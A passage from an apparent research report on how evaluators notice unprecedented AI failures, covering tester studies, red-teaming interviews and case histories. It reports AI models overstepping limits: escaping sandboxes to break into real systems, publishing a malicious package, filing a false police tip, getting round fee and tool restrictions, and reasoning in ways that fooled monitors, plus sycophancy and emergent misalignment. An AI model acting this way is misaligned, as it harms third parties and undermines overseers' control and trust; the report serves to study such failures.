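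In the trials that did use new problems, the researchers generally chose problems to which the training would apply. The Delft pilots practised with uneven thrust, and the main test required them to manage it. Evaluators cannot assume their training will apply, because nobody knows which principle the next unprecedented failure will involve. In a harder test, one team would design the training and another team, which had not seen it, would choose the problems.

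The problems also had known right answers. Observers can see whether a pilot reaches the runway, and doctors can score a diagnosis. Every patient in the two diagnosis experiments had a disease, and every flight in the Delft tests had a fault. The trials therefore measured how well people dealt with real problems, but not how often they would have seen a problem where there was none. Training that makes evaluators more suspicious could raise their hit rate in such a test but also produce more false alarms than their team can investigate.

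## Studies of working testers, outsiders and mixed groups

A software tester's job is much more like an evaluator's than a pilot's is. Testers search a product for faults that nobody has listed, and nobody can tell them afterwards how many they missed. Researchers have watched some testers work and have interviewed hackers and people who test AI models. These studies are good evidence of what testers know and what hinders them, but much weaker evidence of who finds the most faults.

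### Recognising a software failure without a script

Many companies test software with scripts that specify each step and the expected result. In exploratory testing, the tester decides what to try next based on what just happened, and has to judge for herself whether the result is right. Software engineers call the basis for this judgment a test oracle.

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012), in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, filmed eight professionals who thought aloud as they tested their own companies' products, mainly engineering software. Only three were primarily testers. The others were experts on the product or on its users' work, some of them from customer service. In 12 sessions they recognised 88 failures, which the researchers classified by the main kind of knowledge needed to recognise each one.

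| Main knowledge used | Example | Failures | Found outside the area being tested | Needed at most one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How this product works | A report marked as up to date changes completely when refreshed | 41 | 7 | 46% |
| Software in general | The program crashes | 27 | 11 | 48% |
| The users' field | The program writes instructions for steel-cutting machines for parts made of concrete | 20 | 0 | 80% |

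People who knew how the product normally behaved found nearly half the failures. They compared new features with similar ones, or changed features with how they had worked before. They could often tell that a change was wrong without being able to say exactly what the right behaviour would be. This is the detection without diagnosis that the recognition-primed model predicts, and it happened in ordinary office work as well as in firefighting. So if an AI tester says that a model seems "off" but can't say how it should have replied, that alone is a poor reason to dismiss her.

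Testers who knew the users' field found a different sort of fault. One noticed that a filter was selecting parts by the wrong number. The filter did what its programmer intended, so a colleague who didn't know the field would probably have passed it. Another saw that a view labelling every dimension of a building looked fine with the small models used as test data but would be unreadable for a building of realistic size. AI evaluators could easily miss a similar fault if they tested a companion chatbot only in short conversations.

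Four out of five of these domain failures appeared immediately or after a single condition was met, so finding them took little skill in designing tests. A psychiatrist or teacher might therefore find serious faults in a model soon after starting to use it as a patient or pupil would.

The testers found 18 of the 88 failures, about a fifth, while doing something other than testing their target, such as preparing data or following a hunch. Itkonen and colleagues call these windfall failures. They are encouraging after the gorilla experiments, but most were unexpected error messages or functions that plainly misbehaved, and the researchers didn't count the subtler failures that appeared on screen and went unnoticed. In an older experiment they cite, people recognised only 70% of the visible failures.

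The study has other limits. Managers chose participants they considered good testers, and several participants said they had found more than usual with an observer sitting next to them. One researcher did most of the coding. Nobody checked whether developers agreed that the reported faults were real, so the testers' false-alarm rate is unknown. The failures were also new instances of familiar kinds, such as crashes, wrong results and missing functions, rather than unprecedented kinds of failure.

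### Two kinds of knowledge in one head

Itkonen and colleagues describe an earlier spreadsheet experiment that compared accountants with people who knew nothing of accounting, and experienced spreadsheet users with beginners. Either kind of expertise helped people find errors, but those who had both did far better than everyone else. This suggests that hiring one person who knows the product and another who knows the field may not be enough, even if the two kinds of knowledge expose different faults.

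One possible reason is that some errors look wrong only to someone who can combine two facts. An accountant may know that a total is implausible, and a spreadsheet expert may know that a formula has skipped a row, but neither has a reason to tell the other. In the invented case of the notes file, someone who knew both what documentation looks like and how the test machine resets could become suspicious immediately.

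Experience in testing has a more mixed record. In another experiment that Itkonen and colleagues review, experienced testers overlooked fewer of the categories that a set of tests should cover, but made more mistakes of certain kinds. Experience also helped less as the software became more complex. Checklists reduced every type of mistake, which is a good argument for using them when somebody knows the categories in advance. They can fail when nobody does, as with the medical students who received a list without the right diagnosis.

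### Hackers and in-house testers

In *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) compared people inside and outside software companies by interviewing 25 testers and "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws to report them. Both groups described much the same process of gathering information, working out how the program operates, deciding where it is exposed, exploring, recognising a flaw and reporting it.

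The groups differed more in their experience. Hackers had typically worked on many programs and learned from competitions, from one another and from published reports of flaws. In-house testers had learned mostly from their own company's products and past bugs. This resembles the difference between the business consultants and the restaurant managers, and if Barnett and Koslowski's theory is right, the hackers should do better with an unfamiliar flaw.

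Testers had the advantage when reporting flaws. They knew the developers, shared their vocabulary and could usually get them to listen, while hackers often struggled to convince a company that a flaw was real or serious. Outsiders may therefore be better at noticing flaws, and insiders at getting others to act on them. However, the study relied on people's accounts of their work and did not compare what each group found when testing the same program.

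### What the first AI red teamers knew

Outsiders also created much of the early practice of red teaming chatbots. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They included professors, security testers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Most tested the models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity, and some did so because they worried about what the models might do.

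Specialist training did not always carry over to new kinds of models. A member of one professional red team said the team had begun with a formal method from academic research, which suited models whose output is a number. When the output became text, the team still aimed to break the model, but it dropped its old tools and started over, trying things and collecting what worked, as hobbyists on Twitter were doing.

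The red teamers relied on experience of how models responded instead of theory, and most of that experience was borrowed from one another. One estimated that the active community was about a dozen people on Twitter, who shared ideas in group chats and tried variations on them. Many participants had given up trying to explain the models and mixed things together to see what happened, which Inie and colleagues describe as an "alchemist mindset". One participant rejected the idea that he had a toolbox, because people usually know what a tool does.

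Hatano and Inagaki would be wary of this alchemist mindset, and the participants did find that a prompt that worked one day could fail the next because developers kept changing the models. But the mindset was also reasonable, since nobody could explain much of what the models did and a confident false theory might have narrowed the participants' search. One participant valued it because it kept him from believing too much in his own account of the models.

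Open-ended play also turned up failures that the player was not looking for. One participant tried out a counselling model by telling it about his problems, "nothing crazy", and it suggested that he kill himself. He was using the model as a troubled person might, not attacking it. Like the chance finds in ordinary software, this failure was obvious once it appeared.

The community probably missed some discoveries because its members kept poor records. Most participants relied on memory, scattered notes and screenshots to keep track of their prompts and the models' answers, though many thought they should have a more organised system. If an oddity makes sense only after four examples, a tester who has lost the first three won't understand it from the fourth alone.

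These interviews cannot show which backgrounds work best. The researchers began with those most active in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so people who tried and failed quietly were unlikely to be included. A separate user study with 92 participants, which Inie and colleagues cite, found that people without special training could get past a model's restrictions, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

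Much of the work also had a known target. One participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want, and several described games such as extracting a drug recipe. Testers playing such a game know in advance what counts as success, so they need ingenuity but do not have to recognise a failure that nobody has thought to forbid.

### What stops red teamers from finding failures

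By 2025 red teaming had become a job, with managers and deadlines. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI, or worked closely with those who did, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Few can have worked with models long enough to develop a sense of what behaviour is normal.

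Some employers decided beforehand what counted as a failure. An expert in risk management, brought in to test a government chatbot, received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce them. At a social media company, four people monitored the comments that a model wrote under users' posts. Each had a separate set of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords. Such testing amounts to running a benchmark by hand. The testers could have noticed anything a human reader can, but their instructions gave them no reason to look for failures outside their lists.

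Knowing the developers well could narrow the search too. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained lean towards the faults its training suggests, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". This directly challenges the view that evaluators need to understand training. But it is one person's opinion, and it concerns knowledge of a particular team's methods and defences more than of how training works in general. Still, it is what one would expect from Bilalić and colleagues' chess experiments.

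Expertise in the users' field also had limits. Psychologists advising a company on its therapy chatbot recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users became impatient, confused or annoyed when a machine gave them, so the company had to shorten them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist but had no experience of how people respond to a chatbot. This example is more about design than testing, but a psychologist who evaluated the chatbot by imagining how patients respond in a clinic might have missed the same problem.

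Few teams filled this gap by asking users. When the researchers asked participants whom their testing was meant to protect, the answers were vague and varied. One company recruited aggressive users to attack its models alongside the professionals. That would help with malicious use but would reveal little about the risks to a lonely teenager or a trusting pensioner.

### What stops their findings from counting

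Testers who find problems may be unwelcome. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding means delay and expense. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win.

In another case, a red team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and made it issue fake disaster warnings. Managers were at first amused and thought the material might be useful for publicity. Once they understood that the weakness lay in the system's architecture and that the defenders had no remedy, they found the problem too serious to accept and angrily ordered the testers to stop.

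The testers rarely had enough power to insist on their concerns. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst. A company with that aim has little use for a tester who reports a harm unknown to regulators.

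The work also drives experienced people away, and they take with them whatever they learned but never wrote down. Several participants found it distressing to review violent or pornographic material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography changed jobs or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

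Ren and colleagues heard mainly from the testers, and a manager might have described the same disputes differently. They also had only 17 participants, all in one country, so they cannot say how common such pressure is. But OpenAI's decision to overrule its own testers shows that the problem is not limited to China or to junior staff. A low number of reported failures may therefore mean that testers found few, or that they found many and learned not to report them.

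### Whether AI red teaming belongs to cybersecurity

Researchers disagree about which profession should test AI systems. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cybersecurity red teaming and should merge with it. An AI product is a model surrounded by many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target the weakest part, whether that is the model or the software. Parts that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination, so testers have to examine the whole system.

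They also argue that security testers have decades of practice that AI testers lack, including rules for conducting a test, models of realistic attackers and procedures for disclosing a flaw. They draw on a review of 168 papers that shows how separate the two fields are. None of the 69 cybersecurity papers described a red team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 AI papers described scanning a system for weaknesses or the preparatory stage before a security test.

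Sinha and colleagues reject the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They concede several of the differences. AI models fail in ways that people do not predict, and it is often unclear how to search for failures that appear only in rare situations. Many well-known weaknesses also have no fix. The manager in Ren and colleagues' study was therefore taking a risk by telling testers to ignore documented attacks on the assumption that engineers would already have dealt with them.

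AISI's incident of July 2026 offers evidence for both sides. Security staff caught it, but the adversary was the software under test. Sinha and colleagues had mentioned that possibility in 2025 and compared it to the threat from a disloyal employee. But they thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk at the time or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, a judgement that later events have made out of date.

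In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teams should include a wider range of people. They point out that red teaming began in military planning as a way of challenging assumptions, and criticize AI companies for reducing it to finding flaws in finished models. They would have technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values and domain specialists for effects in the real world. Red teaming would start before anything is built, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. They also cite research that found that most company red teamers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics.

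The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists and sociologists for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists for weapons. The papers differ on when specialists join, which matters for unprecedented failures. Sinha and colleagues would consult them if the test's goals include the relevant risk, so somebody must already have thought of it. For example, a psychiatrist brought in to assess psychological harm can't be the first to notice that harm.

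Neither paper tests its proposal. To settle the argument, researchers would have to give the same AI system to a team of security specialists and a mixed team of equal size, then compare what each team found and what it wrongly flagged.

### Prize-winning outsiders

There is better evidence that people from distant fields can solve problems that specialists could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that researchers in the laboratories of 26 firms had failed to solve. The company InnoCentive announced the problems to a network of up to 80,000 scientists and offered prizes. More than 12,000 expressed interest, and judges assessed the entries without knowing who had sent them. Outsiders solved about 30% of the problems.

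In Jeppesen and Lakhani's study, solvers who judged their expertise to be further from the problem's field were more likely to win. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret this as a second advantage of being on the margin, since women have often been outside the inner circles of science.

Their explanation is that a problem's difficulty depends partly on how a person represents it. A circle is easier to describe by its radius than by horizontal and vertical coordinates, while the reverse is true of a rectangle. A physicist, for example, solved a stubborn chemical engineering problem by treating it as an electromagnetism problem. When specialists share a representation that makes a problem hard, an outsider may find it easy because they represent it differently.

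The contests differ from evaluation in ways that all favour the outsider, so they are weaker evidence for hiring evaluators from distant fields than they first seem. First, somebody had already noticed the problem and written it down, whereas an unprecedented failure has to be noticed before anyone can describe it or offer a prize for it. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clearly stated problem and a test for solutions as essential to such a contest. When the British Parliament offered a prize in 1714 for finding longitude at sea, it specified how accurate the answer had to be, and the clockmaker John Harrison could set to work on it.

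The contest also included only problems that the firms' own specialists had failed to solve, so its results don't measure how often insiders succeed in general.

Finally, a contest needs only one good answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani compared winners with losing entrants, which makes their evidence better than a collection of success stories. But the firm could easily reject wrong entries because it had a standard to judge them by. An evaluation team has no such standard for strange behaviour, so it has to investigate each outsider's suspicion before it knows which one is right. If 50 newcomers each raise 20 oddities and one of the thousand is a real and unknown failure, the newcomers have succeeded by the rules of a contest, but the team may never get to that one.

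The contestants were also scientists, and they chose problems they thought they could contribute to. They were outsiders to the field but experts in something else, so the study doesn't support hiring people with no relevant expertise. It does suggest that consulting experts from distant fields is useful once an insider has found something puzzling. For example, a team that had noticed the notes file could ask a biologist, an accountant and a fraud investigator how information might be passing between runs that are supposed to be separate.

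### Why a mixed team can miss what one member saw

Putting insiders and outsiders on the same team combines these strengths only if each member's observations reach the others, and experiments on group discussion show that they often don't.

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best choice given all the facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only a few of the best candidate's strengths. Those groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

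Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a chance $p$ of bringing it up, and $n$ people know it, then the chance that anybody mentions it is

$$P(\text{mentioned}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know ($p = 0.3$), a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. This calculation assumes that members speak up independently, which overstates how well a group shares information. In a real discussion, several people can confirm a shared fact and make it seem important, but nobody else can confirm a fact that only one member knows. Members have also usually formed a preference from the shared facts before they start talking, and would have to change their minds in front of colleagues who agree with them.

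The result held up in 2012, when Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups spent far more of their discussion on information everyone already had than on information only one member had, and they did better when they shared more of the latter. When information was divided among members, groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than when everyone had all of it. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

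Suppose four evaluators divide up the runs of the bug-fixing agent. One sees an agent leave a file of notes. Another sees an agent open an unfamiliar file before reading the bug report. The third notices that later runs finish faster than earlier ones, and the fourth has heard that somebody recently changed the script that resets the machine. These observations would be hard to explain away together, although each has an innocent explanation. But all four evaluators know the pass rate and the release date, so they will probably discuss those when they meet. The four keyword monitors at the social media company would have been even less likely to put such observations together, since they talked only about their lists.

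The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer, whereas in many real meetings they point to the right one. The experiments also understate the danger, because the students knew that the information they had been given about the candidates was relevant to their choice. An evaluator who has seen something slightly odd may not realise that it is worth mentioning. The experiments also had a right answer that the full set of facts supported, but a team facing an unprecedented failure may share everything its members know and still not understand the failure.

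Appointing someone to disagree is a familiar remedy for groups that settle on an answer too soon. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence, after failing to foresee the 1973 war, created a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. An appointed dissenter can make a team defend its conclusion that a model is safe, but she can't bring up an unshared observation in a colleague's notes. Sandra Ford did not have this problem in 1981, because all the drug requests came to her desk.

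## How new AI failures were first recognized

AI companies and independent researchers have published accounts, often with dates, of several failures that surprised them. Readers can work out from these who noticed each failure first, what revealed it and how long everyone else took to recognize it. In the two best-known cases, someone with relevant knowledge was uneasy before the harm became public, but their unease didn't change what happened. In other cases, the evidence went unnoticed in a company's own logs for months because nobody had searched for it.

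### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

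OpenAI described its review of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff scored the model on sets of test questions, ran safety tests and gave the new version to a small number of users to see how they liked it. Experienced model designers also spent a lot of time talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". The scores were good and the users seemed happy, but some of the designers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the update.

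The designers sensed a problem but did not name it, so the common retelling, in which the experts' intuition was right, is only partly true. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Yet OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out sycophancy. Researchers outside the company had also studied the problem for years. The designers therefore had a category that fitted, but they described what they sensed in milder terms.

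The case is therefore little evidence of how people recognise an unprecedented failure. It does show that long experience with AI models can let people notice a change without knowing what it is, as Klein's recognition-primed decision model predicts.

Knowing how the model was trained could have helped evaluators diagnose the problem. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer. An evaluator who knew about the new reward and had heard that the tone felt off would have had a good reason to test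 for flattery. OpenAI has not said whether any of its testers knew both.

The user trial's good result should not have counted for much against the testers' judgment. The trial measured, among other things, whether people gave the model a thumbs-up, and a model that has learned to seek approval will do well on that measure. The trial was therefore prone to miss the same problem as the training.

Lambert thinks OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and that researchers whose main skill is raising scores will tend to trust scores over a gut feeling. He writes that slightly weird models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. He adds that people at leading laboratories often use special prompts or versions of a model that ordinary users never see. As a result, a tester who has used a model for a long time may still have a poor idea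 of what it is like for everyone else.

After the launch, staff watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The public had exposed in roughly three days what the review had missed. Users had no special expertise, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they brought it situations that the testers hadn't tried. OpenAI admits that it had not paid much attention to how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

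The company then changed its rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let users opt in to early testing. Former US government technologists writing for Georgetown Law point out that outsiders cannot check whether such promises were kept.

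### A psychiatrist's warning about delusions

The reply about radio signals was dangerous because the user may have been psychotic. Almost two years earlier, in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University Hospital had published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis.

He reasoned that a chatbot's replies are so lifelike that users easily feel there is a person at the other end, while knowing there isn't, and he thought this conflict might feed delusions in vulnerable people. Most users also don't understand how chatbots work, which leaves plenty of room for suspicion. He had no patients to report, so he made up examples of what a patient might come to believe, such as that a foreign intelligence agency was using the chatbot to spy on them.

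This prediction came from knowledge of psychosis, without any study of how developers train models. None of the four steps of recognition had started, because there was nothing yet to notice. An evaluator could have turned the editorial into a test by pretending to be a person with early signs of psychosis, talking to the model for several hours and seeing what it encouraged. There is little sign that developers did this before releasing their models. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety tests it used to block launches focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A man who believes his neighbours are sending him messages isn't malicious, and he may not ask for anything the model is supposed to refuse.

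The problem became widely known in June 2025, almost two years after the editorial, when the New York Times published an investigation by Kashmir Hill. According to Georgetown Law's summary, ChatGPT encouraged one man's suspicion that he was living in a false reality and told him to stop taking prescribed medication. Another man, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, began a romantic relationship with the chatbot, then behaved erratically and died after charging at police officers with a knife. Relatives and a journalist, rather than evaluators, had connected the cases.

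Østergaard returned to the subject that summer in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, in an article whose title described a move "from guesswork to emerging cases". Chatbot users, worried relatives and journalists had been writing to him, and many more people were reading the old editorial. He noted that interest had surged after the April update of GPT-4o. He now put more emphasis on a different cause, that chatbots tend to confirm what a user already believes, with nobody else in the conversation to object.

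He foresaw the harm, but his first explanation put little weight on the training that made models agreeable. People who understood that training had been discussing sycophancy mainly as a source of wrong or flattering answers. A psychiatrist and a training specialist working together might have realized in 2023 that a model rewarded for agreement would sooner or later agree with a delusion, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

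Some clinical evidence has appeared since then, but it is limited. Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking stimulants and sleeping very little, so nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that using a chatbot might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since doctors may not have asked about chatbots. But the notes can't show whether the chatbot made a patient ill or the patient was already ill and turned to the chatbot.

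In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so this figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their symptoms either.

Researchers began testing for the failure soon after it was named. In September 2025, Au Yeung and colleagues published a benchmark of 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional over 12 turns. The eight models they tested tended to go along with the delusion instead of challenging it. The method would not have been hard to carry out in 2023, but evaluation teams then had nobody who took the possibility seriously.

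### Break-ins that nobody was looking for

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking two days later whether its own models had done anything similar, and this is how it found its most serious incidents of the year.

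Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs of its hacking exercises and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of a real organisation. An outside partner had built the exercises, which were supposed to be sealed off, and both companies had overlooked a configuration error. In the worst case for the victim, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

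The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. The reviewers took a day to find it. They had the same skills in June as in July, and had gained only the knowledge that such break-ins could happen. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Even a search for a known kind of failure can miss cases. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search, which relied on an AI agent to pick out relevant transcripts quickly, had overlooked a whole set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR's upcoming independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It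 found no other incident as severe.

Explaining the incidents took longer than finding them. On 30 July, Anthropic judged that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which concerns the model's own aims and conduct. According to its prompt, Claude had no internet access, and it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, so it seemed to have made an honest mistake.

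By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the output came from a real system.

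The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which they call biased reasoning. They also wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it said it believed. Their first explanation was coherent and convenient, and it took controlled experiments to overturn it. Anthropic's new automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, made the same mistake in testing. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

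Investigative skill helped more here than knowledge of training. The researchers changed one thing at a time and looked at what the model did as well as what it wrote. When they searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning, they found no definite cause, though some evidence suggested that extra alignment training reduces it.

Anthropic says the incidents were more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment. For example, it had seen an earlier Claude model talk itself into price-fixing in a simulated business. On that view, the break-ins involved a known mechanism in a new setting. The company's pre-release tests missed the behavior because they had never included a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signs of whether it was real.

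### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia Police Department, asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of a suspect.

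The test's rules prohibited Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Whoever wrote them was probably thinking of damage to websites. A detective or a victim's relative would have seen that entering false testimony in an ordinary text box can do harm. The testers of engineering software in Itkonen and colleagues' study similarly caught errors because they knew what people would do with the program's output.

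The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it arrived, and stopped the test process the same day. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic said it had informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review.

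The order of the search explains much of the 72 days. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company began in July with its hacking exercises, then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. At first it looked only for incidents as bad as the break-ins, and when it found none, it looked for less serious behaviour. That order was sensible for a company worried about break-ins, but it left a false witness statement until near the end of the search.

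The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. In a separate test, Claude was told to fill in a government form and stop before the last step. Several times it submitted the form, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

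Most of these incidents have an innocent explanation when read individually. Someone who saw only the link-shortener might consider it a clever workaround, and someone who saw only the form might blame a badly designed website. Anthropic grouped most of the cases under the name "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as defining this as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed. The name fits the fee and the link-shorteners, but it fits the tip less well because no restriction blocked Claude there. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content. If so, Claude failed to recognize that a real person would read what it submitted.

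In the same month, AISI's security team caught Claude Mythos 5 within three days because it was watching live network traffic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with that model. The other team, which read its logs after the tests, took 72 days. That gap probably has more to do with when each team looked than with how perceptive it was. Noisy attacks on the internet are also easier to spot than one short message in a police form.

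### Discoveries made by accident

Researchers discover some failures in the lab while studying something else. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an especially strange one in *Emergent Misalignment*. They had been fine-tuning language models, which means giving a finished model extra training on a small set of examples. The examples were computer code with security holes, and the researchers originally wanted to find out whether a model trained this way could describe its own tendency to write insecure code.

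Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then described itself as poorly aligned with human values, although the examples had contained nothing but code. The team followed up by asking it about unrelated subjects, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

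In one comparison meant to find the cause, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and it seemed to matter that the model was secretly harming a user who had asked for ordinary help.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are unusually good evidence of what specialists expected, because the team collected them before the specialists knew which results were real. Their understanding of how developers train models had not led them to expect the effect.

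Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is predictable. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and training sets, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. For models without the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. When they rewrote some training sets in a different format but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, the effect fell by 52.5% on average.

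This explains well where the misalignment will appear, and it might help an evaluator choose which questions to ask. But Li and colleagues knew they were looking for evil answers. A researcher in 2024 could have measured the same distances and had no reason to connect them with a wish to enslave humanity. Li and colleagues' work shows how understanding the cause of a surprising failure can let evaluators test for it routinely, but noticing the failure in the first place is a different achievement.

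In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins accidentally discovered a failure in GPT-3 while examining how GPT models represent tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. When they grouped tokens by similarity, they found a cluster of strange ones, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they prompted GPT-3 to repeat these strings, it couldn't, and its output was instead a different word, an evasion or an insult.

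SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of someone who posted constantly in a Reddit forum where people count upwards. The text OpenAI used to choose its tokens included many of these posts, so the name got its own token. The text used to train the model apparently contained very few of them, so the model had not learned what to do with the token. GPT-2 had used the same vocabulary since 2019, so the flaw had been there for almost four years. Ordinary testers were very unlikely to type that string by chance.

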